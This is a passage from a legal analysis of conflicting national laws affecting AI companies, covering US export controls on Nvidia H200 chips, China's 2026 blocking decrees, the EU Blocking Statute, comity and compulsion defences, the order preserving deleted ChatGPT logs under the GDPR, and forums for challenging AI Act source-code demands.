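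The text therefore does not threaten the AI Act's inspection powers. Every WTO member must consent before it can become part of the organization's rules, and India is among those that have objected. In its May 2026 resolution, the European Parliament was still asking the Commission to ensure that "any WTO text" on electronic commerce left room for democratic control of AI.

The American withdrawal concerned the WTO talks and did not change the USMCA. The Trump administration has since gone back to seeking such promises from individual countries. In an agreement signed in October 2025, for example, Malaysia promised not to require American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. This kind of promise protects American software abroad without restricting what American regulators may demand at home.

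## Export controls and laws that forbid complying with them

A company can face incompatible orders from two governments without having agreed to either, unlike a state that signs two incompatible treaties. This can happen when one country applies export controls to goods in another, and the other country passes a blocking statute, a law that forbids people to comply with specified foreign laws.

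The principles of specificity, rank and date cannot resolve these conflicts, because they apply only within a single legal order. Suppose a US licence allows one shipment of chips to one building in Beijing, while China bans all such chips. The licence is more specific, but a Chinese customs officer has no reason to follow it. Neither law outranks the other, because states are equal under international law. If the later law prevailed, either government could override the other by reissuing its own rule.

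International law requires a state that regulates conduct abroad to have some connection with it, such as the nationality of the people involved or effects within the state's territory. But two states can both have a connection with the same act, and no general rule decides which state's law takes priority.

In 1982, the United States forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway, so the company could not obey both governments. It obeyed France, and the United States barred it from receiving American goods and technology. The conflict ended that November, when President Reagan lifted the controls for political reasons.

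### How US controls follow a chip abroad

US export rules cover American goods and many foreign goods made with American technology. For instance, a foundry abroad needs a US licence before it sends chips to certain listed Chinese companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The rules also cover re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user within a country.

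The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), relaxed the policy for Nvidia's H200, one of the company's most powerful AI chips, and similar products. BIS now considers each application to export them from the United States to users in China on its merits, but it still presumes that it will refuse applications to re-export them to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the same presumption applies to exports from abroad, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first to qualify for the relaxed policy.

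As a result, Nvidia might get a licence to send an H200 from the United States to the X-ray company's Shanghai subsidiary, but BIS would probably not let the company move an identical chip there from Frankfurt.

The controls also depend on who owns the buyer. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. Data centres that had already received such chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip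 guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) considered it mainly a clarification, since the requirement dated from 2023.

In November 2026 the United States also acted against Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, though American technology companies can get exceptions.

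A licence can also restrict what happens to a model trained on the chips. If a Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer the resulting model weights to undisclosed users without authorisation. This is hard to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that buyers can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide the real user.

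### The H200 in 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25 per cent surcharge, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. Under the BIS rule, which took effect on 15 January 2026, applicants must show that the exports will not delay American orders, that the buyer will screen its remote customers, and that the chips are not for military use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

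The rule also caps exports of each chip model to China and Macau at half the quantity supplied for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. Heise's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in* incorrectly describes this ratio as one to one.

That same week, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that H200s could not enter the country, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry and feared that Washington would cut off supplies again. In April 2025, the United States had stopped sales of the weaker H20, which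 Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US controls.

By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Nvidia had shipped none, as The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported. China began to relent in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) described a plan to let leading AI companies buy limited numbers if they applied and gave reasons. That month, a US official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

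By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips in mainland China, of the up to 100,000 the United States had cleared for each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The Chinese government wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland, but it allowed shipments to Hong Kong. The mainland deliveries weaken Brookings' June conclusion that American chip companies had permanently lost the Chinese market.

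### Whether the licences require use inside China

Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that the United States allowed Chinese companies to use the chips only in China, while Beijing allowed them to use the chips only abroad. If both conditions applied, the companies could not use the chips at all. The article is a weak source, and it dates the licences to December 2025, although the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in January that the United States was still processing them. The licences are not public.

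The BIS rule supports the claim in substance. Its more lenient review covers only users located in China or Macau, although the rule has no general requirement that buyers use the chips in China. BIS presumes it will refuse exports to a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere. A company with a licence for Beijing could not send the chips to its data centre in Malaysia without another licence, which it would probably not get.

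A company could satisfy both governments by using the chips in Hong Kong, as long as its licence covered the site. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, while Chinese regulators accept it as outside the mainland. However, Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to power most of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

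### The seller and the buyer

Nvidia faced a broad conflict between a US permission and a Chinese prohibition, not a strict conflict. US law allowed it to sell H200s under licence but did not require it to, so it could obey both governments by not selling. US conditions were also an obstacle. In February Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening terms that the United States wanted for sales to ByteDance, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

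A Chinese buyer could also obey both governments by not buying the chips, or by using them in Hong Kong with the right licence. It would be worse off if it already had chips on the mainland and Chinese officials ordered it to move them abroad. Sending them to Malaysia would be a re-export, and even moving them to Hong Kong could count as a transfer that BIS would presumptively refuse to license. The buyer might have to return them to the United States, which is not a re-export. This would avoid a strict conflict, but the buyer would lose the use of the chips.

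The customer lists could cause a separate problem. Nvidia must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China, and it must get their names from the buyer. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese cloud company that gave Nvidia the names, knowing they would go to BIS, might break that law. The company could ask for approval or give up the purchase.

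### Whether unwritten instructions count as law

Chinese officials did not publish the January instruction or give reasons for it, and The Standard's sources did not know whether it was a formal ban. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) adds that officials did not define "necessary". They had used a similar method against the H20 in August 2025, sending companies notices that discouraged its use, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in January that he did not expect an announcement and would treat purchase orders as the sign of Beijing's approval.

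An unpublished government instruction is not formally law in China, and the country's Administrative Penalty Law bars authorities from basing a penalty on an unpublished rule. But customs can still stop a chip at the border, and a company that needs other permits from the state has good reason to follow the instruction.

Trade law gives more weight to a measure's practical effect. In a 1988 case, Japan had given its chip makers informal guidance not to export below certain prices. It argued that this was not a restriction because companies were free to ignore it. A panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the WTO later took over, held that the guidance was a restriction because companies had enough incentive to comply and the system depended on government action.

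The same test works well for AI companies, because it identifies the instructions they can't safely ignore. The H200 instruction probably meets it, since customs enforced it and the government controlled the approvals. The instruction was also vague enough to leave companies some room to comply and still buy chips, because they could argue that a purchase was necessary. However, an unwritten order is hard to prove, which would matter if a company later asked a foreign court to excuse a breach.

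By August the system looked more like ordinary licensing. Tom's Hardware reports that each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

### China's decrees of April 2026

China has also adopted written rules against foreign controls. Its central government, the State Council, issued Decree 834, on supply chains, on 7 April 2026 and Decree 835, on foreign extraterritorial rules, on 13 April. Law firms give different dates for Decree 835, but Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) and Reed Smith both give 13 April.

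Under Decree 835, the Ministry of Justice leads the work of identifying "improper" foreign measures. It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and organisations. It can also consider "other factors", which gives it wide discretion. Once the ministry has identified a measure, nobody may implement it or help others to implement it. Debevoise notes that the ministry "may" announce its decision, so a company might be subject to a ban that was never announced.

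Suppose the ministry identified the US controls on re-exports. The X-ray company has promised a Shanghai hospital a server now in Frankfurt, but BIS refuses a licence, so the company cancels the delivery. The hospital could sue in a Chinese court for compensation and an order to stop the company from following the US rule. The company's Shanghai subsidiary could ask the ministry for a waiver, because it is a Chinese organisation in what the decree calls a "special situation". The European parent could not ask for one, although the ban appears to cover it too.

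The government could also put the parent on a new Malicious Entity List of foreign people and organisations that promote or take part in implementing an identified measure. "Promote" might cover lobbying for the measure. The penalties include frozen assets, fines, visa refusals and bans on trade or on receiving data from China. They can extend to companies that the listed entity controls, so the Shanghai subsidiary could be penalised for its parent's decision. The ministry can also order a particular company to stop following the foreign measure. If the company disobeys, the authorities can restrict its trade or exclude it from public contracts.

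According to Debevoise, Decree 835 can cover foreign antitrust, anti-corruption and data-protection measures as well as sanctions and export controls, but if another Chinese law governs the subject, that law prevails. China could therefore conceivably use the decree against a foreign AI law that applied to conduct in China.

Decree 834 is more likely to cause a strict conflict for a chip seller. Article 15 lets the government investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal dealings with Chinese partners "in violation of normal market transaction principles". Debevoise thinks China could use it against a company that refuses to sell because of foreign export controls. If Nvidia had agreed to supply a chip and BIS then prohibited the sale, Nvidia would have to choose between breaking US law and risking Chinese penalties. It is unclear whether China would treat obeying an export ban as a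 violation of those principles.

China issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, in response to US sanctions on five Chinese companies, mostly oil refiners, over alleged dealings in Iranian oil. The commerce ministry prohibited Chinese citizens and organisations from recognising, enforcing or complying with the sanctions. According to Reed Smith, the ministry relied on older laws, including blocking rules from 2021, rather than Decree 835.

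### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 against US sanctions that penalised European companies for trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It is narrower than Decree 835, mainly because it applies only to foreign laws listed in advance.

| | China's Decree 835 | EU Blocking Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign laws covered | Any measure that the government identifies as improper | US laws on Cuba and Iran, listed in an annex |
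| Who must not comply | Apparently anyone | Mainly EU residents and companies incorporated in the EU |
| Who may seek a waiver | Chinese citizens and organisations | Anyone under the ban, by applying to the Commission |
| Private lawsuits | Compensation and an order to stop | Compensation; courts can also annul the termination of a contract |
| List of foreign offenders | Malicious Entity List | None |

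US chip controls are not in the annex, so the X-ray company can follow them without breaking the EU statute. If the EU added them, the leading judgment would be *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (C-124/20), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland had ended its phone and internet contracts with the Iranian bank's Hamburg branch soon after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

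The Court held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it acted to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another motive. If it can't, the termination may be void. The national court must then weigh the aims of the statute against the company's freedom to conduct its business, considering the losses the company would face if the contract continued and whether it had asked the Commission for a waiver.

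The judgment shows why a blocking statute often does not create a strict conflict. The statute prohibits a company from dropping a customer because of the foreign law, but not from dropping the same customer for commercial reasons. A company can therefore obey both laws if it has a real commercial reason, but not if the foreign law is its only reason.

### How often governments enforce blocking laws

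Governments have rarely enforced these laws. Debevoise says China used its earlier countermeasures relatively rarely, and the 2021 blocking rules had been in force for more than five years before China issued the first order under them. In the EU, Austria opened a case against the bank BAWAG in 2007, after it closed Cuban customers' accounts to comply with US law. Austria dropped the case once the bank had obtained US permission and restored the accounts. A customer, rather than a government, brought the *Bank Melli* case.

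The penalties are also unequal. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the EU's Blocking Statute is €500,000, while the French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay the United States almost $9 billion for violating its sanctions. Many large European companies left Iran in 2018 despite the Blocking Statute. China has more power over a company with factories or customers there, and in both the EU and China a private lawsuit can succeed without any official action. The lack of past enforcement is therefore a poor guide to the risk from Decree 835.

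### What companies can do

The most direct solution is a licence from the country that imposed the restriction, such as the one BAWAG obtained. To get a licence for chips, the company must pay for testing and disclose its customers, and the government can later change its policy. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion after the United States restricted its H20 chip. A licence also does not oblige the buyer's government to admit the goods.

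A company can instead ask for a waiver from the country that forbids compliance. The European Commission, for example, allowed the securities firm Clearstream to comply with US sanctions on Iran, and in 2023 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge from an investor whose securities were affected. Waivers under China's Decree 835 are less predictable, and Debevoise could not tell whether they would be granted more than occasionally. By applying, a company also reveals to the authorities that it wants to follow the foreign law.

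Some companies could separate their Chinese business from the rest. The X-ray company's Shanghai subsidiary might train its own model on Chinese chips, while the parent used Nvidia's. The company would have to pay for two models, two sets of tests and two engineering teams. Separation also offers only limited legal protection, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent of a Chinese-owned buyer and China's countermeasures can extend to subsidiaries.

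Even buying Chinese chips can recreate the conflict. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules, because the chips were probably designed or made with American technology without a licence. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who implemented the US measure might violate Chinese law. The Shanghai subsidiary would therefore risk an American penalty if it used Ascend chips and a Chinese one if it avoided them only because of the BIS warning.

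The remaining option is to leave one of the markets. This can end most future conflicts, but the company loses its sales there and may still have contracts to perform. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero while Beijing was blocking its chips. An abrupt withdrawal could also prompt an investigation under Decree 834. Debevoise advises companies to revise contract clauses that mention foreign sanctions as grounds for termination, and to avoid announcements that sound discriminatory towards China. This may reduce the risk, but as *Bank Melli* shows, a court can examine a company's actual reason for leaving, whatever wording it used.

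## Foreign law as an excuse for breaking a rule

A company that can't get a licence or a waiver, or leave the market in time, may have to break one of two conflicting laws. It can then ask a court in the country whose law it broke to excuse the breach on the ground that foreign law left the company no choice. An excuse spares the company some or all of the consequences, but both duties remain in force. A rule of priority such as lex specialis instead resolves the conflict by setting one duty aside, so the company does nothing wrong by ignoring it.

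In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued in the United States to recover property that the government had seized during the Second World War. The trial court ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, which it could not do without risking prosecution in Switzerland. The Supreme Court held that the order was valid, but that the trial court should not have dismissed the case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. The trial court could still assume that some of the missing records would have hurt the company's case.

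### What a company or a state must show

Foreign sovereign compulsion is a defence, used mainly in antitrust cases, for a company that a foreign government forced to break US law. Under the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), the government must have ordered the conduct, not just allowed it, and disobedience must carry a significant risk of substantial penalties. Some courts also expect the company to have made every effort to obey US law, for instance by asking its own government for an exemption. The defence covers only the conduct that the government compelled.

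The defence succeeded in a 1970 case about Venezuelan oil, because Venezuela's oil ministry closely supervised sales and could stop a company from shipping oil. It failed in *United States v. Brodie* (2001), where the defendants relied on Canadian and British blocking statutes against the US embargo on Cuba. The court thought a prosecution under those statutes would be very difficult and found no evidence that they had been enforced.

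Comity balancing applies only when there is a "true conflict", meaning that foreign law requires what US law forbids. The severity of the foreign penalty doesn't matter. The court then weighs the conflict against other factors, such as the parties' nationality, where the important conduct took place, the effect on foreign relations, and whether Americans would accept a similar order from a foreign court. If the balance favours the defendant, the court reads the US statute as not covering the conduct and dismisses the case, which is closer to resolving the conflict than to excusing a breach.

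Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, states have no similar excuse based on their own law when they break a treaty. The one exception, in Article 46, applies when a state's consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. After the US Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín* that Texas did not have to follow the International Court of Justice, Texas executed José Medellín in August 2008. The following January, the International Court held that the United States had breached an order to prevent the execution, and the division of powers between Washington and Texas was no defence.

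The rule for states is strict because a state writes its own laws and could otherwise escape any treaty by passing a statute. A company facing conflicting laws from two governments usually wrote neither, so excusing it is fairer. This reasoning also explains the emphasis on good faith, since a company that lobbied its own government for a prohibition has a weaker case for using it as an excuse.

### Ordering evidence that foreign law protects

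Courts also use comity to decide whether to demand evidence from abroad. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nat. Ind. Aéro. v. U. S. Dist. Court* (1987), usually called *Aérospatiale*. Victims of a light aircraft crash in Iowa sued the two French state-owned companies that made the plane. The companies refused to hand over documents except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad, because a French blocking statute prohibited other methods.

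The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that American judges did not have to try it first. They should instead examine the facts of each case and the interests of both countries. A foreign blocking statute cannot remove a US court's power to order evidence. It matters only as far as its wording and enforcement show that the foreign state has a real interest in keeping specific kinds of material secret. The Court listed five relevant factors:

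1. How important the information is to the lawsuit
2. How specific the request is
3. Whether the information originated in the United States
4. Whether there are other ways to obtain it
5. How far refusing the request would harm important American interests, or granting it would harm those of the other country

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, which the company normally erased within 30 days. The New York Times and other news publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls were more likely to delete their chats.

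In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether any law prevented it from keeping the deleted chats. OpenAI mentioned "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve from then on all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if privacy laws required deletion, and made no exception for European users.

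*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) explains that the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose data OpenAI never stored. OpenAI kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

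OpenAI challenged the order twice without making a specific argument based on foreign law. In a letter of 14 May, OpenAI (2025) referred to its legal and regulatory commitments around the world but named no foreign statute. Two days later Wang refused to reconsider. She had asked about legal obstacles, and she took OpenAI's statement that it was taking steps to comply as the answer. She did not discuss comity. In its formal objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the logs were irrelevant and the burden disproportionate, but cited neither the GDPR nor *Aérospatiale*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

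The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the continuing duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to store the logs it had already preserved, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The preservation order therefore covered European users' deleted chats for about four and a half months. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 website domains, wherever the users were. Some of these domains are Spanish or British, so a few European accounts may still be affected.

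### Whether the order conflicted with the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in many circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs it. Article 5(1)(e) limits how long a company may keep data that identifies people. The law firm Kennedys, which Campbell quotes, concluded that the order conflicted with both provisions.

The conflict is plausible but not certain, because Article 17 has exceptions. One covers legal obligations, but only those under the law of the EU or a member state, so an American order doesn't qualify. Another lets a company keep data that are necessary for legal claims, and its wording is not limited to European courts. But OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that it needed every deleted chat, because it told Judge Stein that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 per cent of the data had nothing to do with their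 claims.

Article 48 of the GDPR restricts the enforcement of foreign orders to transfer or disclose personal data, so it has little bearing on an order to store such data. It could matter more for a later order in the same case that gave the publishers access to 20 million chats, if any of those chats came from Europe. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company removed or masked identifying information and complied after losing its appeal to the district judge.

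OpenAI has not said publicly whether it thinks either order violated the GDPR. Lightcap, its chief operating officer, answered that question in June 2025 by saying that the company "must follow the law" and was challenging the demand. Stuckey, also of OpenAI, gave the same answer about the 20 million chats. The company may be cautious because a European regulator could use an admission against it.

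The digital-rights group EFF objected that the order also disregarded deletion rights in 19 US states. Those rights are less of a problem for OpenAI, because state privacy laws generally let companies comply with court orders. The GDPR has no general exception for orders from American courts.

### Applying the five factors

Wang's orders do not go through the *Aérospatiale* factors. For the deleted chats of European users, they might have come out like this:

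| Factor | Facts | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Some users may have deleted evidence of infringement, but nothing suggests that Europeans did so more often | Keeping the chats, weakly |
| Specificity | The order covered deleted chats on every subject | Erasing them |
| Origin | Users wrote the prompts in Europe, but an American company's models wrote the answers | Neither |
| Alternatives | OpenAI had tens of billions of other chats to sample, and the publishers could study deletions outside Europe | Erasing them |
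| National interests | The United States wants evidence for copyright cases; the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right | Disputed |

On balance, these factors support excluding European users, as the parties eventually agreed to do. The EU's interest deserves more weight than France's did in *Aérospatiale*, because the GDPR protects individuals across the EU economy and was not written to obstruct American lawsuits.

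Still, OpenAI might have lost the argument. Storing chats in a locked system is less intrusive than giving them to an opponent, and American judges have even ordered disclosure despite the GDPR. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), for example, a federal court in California applied similar factors and required a company to produce a British employee's emails.

### How much a foreign government's account of its law counts

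A company that uses foreign law as a defense has to prove what that law requires, and its government may offer to help. In 2005 American buyers of vitamin C sued four Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices. The manufacturers largely admitted agreeing on prices but said Chinese law required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in the Chinese government's first official appearance in a US court. The trial court rejected this defense and in 2013 awarded the buyers about $148 million.

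The Second Circuit reversed that judgment in 2016, holding that it had to accept the ministry's account if it was reasonable. In June 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that a court owes a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive (SCOTUSblog, *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*). The statement's weight depends on how clear and well supported it is, who made it and why, and how transparent the foreign legal system is. Howe on the Court's *Opinion analysis respectful consideration but not deference required on foreign law questions* (2018) explains that courts should be more cautious if the government has contradicted itself or is speaking in the middle of a lawsuit. Both concerns applied here, since China had told the WTO that it gave up export administration of vitamin C from January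 2002, and the ministry openly shared an interest with the manufacturers.

In 2021 the Second Circuit again ordered the case dismissed, by two votes to one. This time it began with the Chinese regulations and the industry's own records. Since 2002, exporters had needed a seal on their contracts from an official trade chamber, which was supposed to check the price against industry agreements. The court gave considerable weight to the ministry's authority over foreign trade, but took the ministry's claims about compulsion with "more than a grain of salt".

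Judge Wesley dissented because the chamber had set only a minimum price, $3.35 per kilogram, while the manufacturers had at one point agreed on $9.20. He thought each manufacturer could have obeyed both countries' laws by choosing its own price at or above the minimum. The majority replied that Chinese law also required the manufacturers to coordinate market prices. That reply is debatable, since one manufacturer's executive testified that nobody outside the company had ordered it to charge more than $3.35.

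The gap between the two prices also shows why the choice of doctrine matters. A compulsion defence would probably have failed for the higher prices, because China seems to have used the seals to enforce only the minimum. Comity succeeded because the court asked what Chinese law required, regardless of how strictly officials enforced it.

### If an AI company pleads a Chinese blocking order

China adopted Decree 835 only in April 2026, so what follows is an inference from these older cases. Suppose BIS refuses the X-ray company a licence to move its server from Frankfurt to Shanghai, but China's justice ministry orders the company by name to deliver it. The company delivers the server, and the US government seeks a penalty.

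The order would help the company prove compulsion because it names the company and requires a particular act. A general ban on following US controls would be weaker evidence, since the company might lawfully cancel the delivery for commercial reasons, as in *Bank Melli*. The company would also have to show a real risk of punishment. Under the reasoning in *Brodie*, China's short record of enforcing blocking orders would count against the company. The company should therefore document any threats from officials and its own requests for relief from both governments.

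Even with that evidence, the defence would probably fail. Comity worked in the vitamin C case because the court could read a broadly worded antitrust statute as not covering the conduct. US export rules expressly cover shipments between foreign countries, which leaves much less room for interpretation. A judge would also hesitate to let a foreign order override a national-security rule meant to stop this kind of delivery, especially if the US government itself brought the case. The order might still persuade the judge or BIS to reduce the penalty.

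The company would have a better chance in a private lawsuit over evidence. If an American publisher sued a Chinese AI developer and asked for training records stored in Shanghai, the developer could offer a sample or a summary and ask the Chinese authorities to approve it. A flat refusal would be risky. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt findings against Chinese banks that had withheld records because Chinese law forbade disclosure. The banks had not shown good faith, and the records were essential to a national-security investigation, which a copyright suit would not involve.

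A letter from a Chinese ministry would carry more weight if it quoted a published rule that predated the lawsuit. The ministry could not do that for an unwritten instruction such as the one about Nvidia's H200 chips.

### Whether national courts favour their own law

Justice Blackmun, joined by three other justices, made the main objection to balancing in his partial dissent in *Aérospatiale*. He warned that a "pro-forum bias" was likely to affect the balancing, because judges know their own procedures best and few have experience with foreign legal systems. Foreign governments cannot take part in every case, and higher courts rarely review orders about evidence before the trial ends. He wanted judges to use the treaty procedure first in most cases, because it was a compromise the governments had already negotiated. He also noted that the United States might regret a precedent that let foreign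 courts demand American companies' records, a concern that now applies to AI developers with valuable training data and model weights.

Some evidence supports his prediction. In *Court-Ordered Law Breaking* (2015), the lawyer Geoffrey Sant collected American decisions and argued that judges were increasingly ordering people to violate foreign law. But the collection cannot measure bias, because companies and their opponents often settle the easier disputes themselves, and some foreign prohibitions are too broad or too rarely enforced to deserve much weight.

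The reply to Blackmun is that automatic respect for foreign law would be worse, because any government could then protect its companies from American courts by passing a blocking statute. Read literally, the French statute would have stopped an American judge from asking a French company even simple questions. The majority also thought that foreign companies selling in the United States should face the same procedures as their American competitors. Balancing does not always favour local law, and in the vitamin C case it cost American buyers an award of about $148 million.

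Blackmun was probably right about the bias, but his remedy works only where governments have agreed on a reasonably quick procedure. No treaty reconciles US chip controls with Decree 835. In disputes over evidence, courts could adopt a more modest safeguard by requiring the party that relies on foreign law to identify the provision and propose a narrower order. OpenAI did not do so in its filings of May and June 2025, which left the judges with little European law to weigh.

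## Choosing the court or regulator, and limits on double punishment

The choice of court matters if judges tend to favour the law they know best. Most international tribunals get their authority in a dispute from one treaty and can rule only on breaches of that treaty. They may use other treaties to interpret it, but they can't enforce those treaties. A government therefore chooses a forum partly based on which treaty best supports its case. Companies face a similar problem when several regulators can investigate the same AI system and each can impose its own fine.

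### Three disputes that turned on the forum

Ireland took its complaint about the MOX Plant, a nuclear facility at Sellafield, to two sets of arbitrators. In the case under the regional treaty on the North-East Atlantic, it asked for parts of two reports that the United Kingdom had withheld. The arbitrators in that case rejected the claim in July 2003 by two votes to one. They applied the treaty's definition of environmental information and declined to apply a broader one from a convention that neither country had ratified.

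Ireland argued under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that the plant would pollute the Irish Sea. The Independent reported that in June 2003 the arbitrators refused to order immediate measures that would in effect have closed the plant. They also suspended the case because the EU's Court of Justice might have jurisdiction over it.

The European Commission then sued Ireland for going to arbitration, and the United Kingdom supported the Commission. The Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006). Because the European Community had also joined the Convention, and Community law already regulated most of what Ireland was complaining about, the articles Ireland relied on were part of Community law. Member states had promised not to take disputes about that law anywhere else. The Court also found that Ireland should have informed and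 consulted the Community institutions first.

Ireland withdrew its claim in 2007, and no tribunal ever decided whether the plant was polluting the sea unlawfully. The plant closed in 2011 for commercial reasons.

In 2000 the EU and Chile took a dispute about swordfish to two bodies. Chile would not let Spanish boats land their catch in its ports, and said it was protecting the stock. The EU complained to the WTO that Chile was obstructing trade. Chile complained to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that the EU was failing to conserve the fish. Each side could have won in the forum it had chosen, and the two rulings would not have resolved the dispute. They suspended both cases in 2001 and later settled.

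The third dispute began when Mexico put a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which mainly affected American corn syrup. Mexico considered the tax a response to American barriers against its sugar. It had tried to challenge those barriers under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but said the United States had blocked the appointment of a panel. When the United States challenged the tax at the WTO, Mexico asked the WTO panel to decline the case so that a NAFTA panel could consider the whole dispute. In 2006 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a panel may not decline a case that is properly before it, and that it could not itself decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA. Mexico lost the case, and no tribunal ruled on its complaint about sugar.

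### Where to challenge an AI inspection

Suppose that in 2029 a German authority demands the source code of the X-ray software, and that a British company makes it. The company thinks the demand is unlawful. Three forums could consider it:

| | WTO panel | Tribunal under the EU–UK trade agreement | German courts and the EU's Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | The British government | The British government | The company |
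| Law | WTO agreements | The EU–UK agreement, including its clause on source code | The AI Act and EU fundamental rights |
| Main question | Does the rule restrict trade more than necessary? | Does an exception allow the demand? | Did the authority try other means first? |
| Remedy | The EU must change the measure or face trade retaliation | The EU must change the measure or face trade retaliation | The court cancels the demand |

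A WTO panel would first have to decide whether the software is a good or a service, a question WTO members have never settled. If it is a good, the panel would probably apply the agreement on technical barriers to trade. That agreement does not ban demands for source code, so the company's strongest treaty argument would be unavailable. The tribunal under the EU–UK agreement could consider that argument, but only if the British government chose to bring the case.

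The company can sue by itself in Germany, and the German court can refer questions to the Court of Justice. But it cannot rely on the source-code clause there, because the EU–UK agreement gives private parties no rights in domestic courts. The Court of Justice also normally refuses to review whether EU laws comply with WTO rules. The company would instead have to argue that the authority had not first exhausted testing and document checks, as the AI Act requires, or that the demand interfered disproportionately with its trade secrets.

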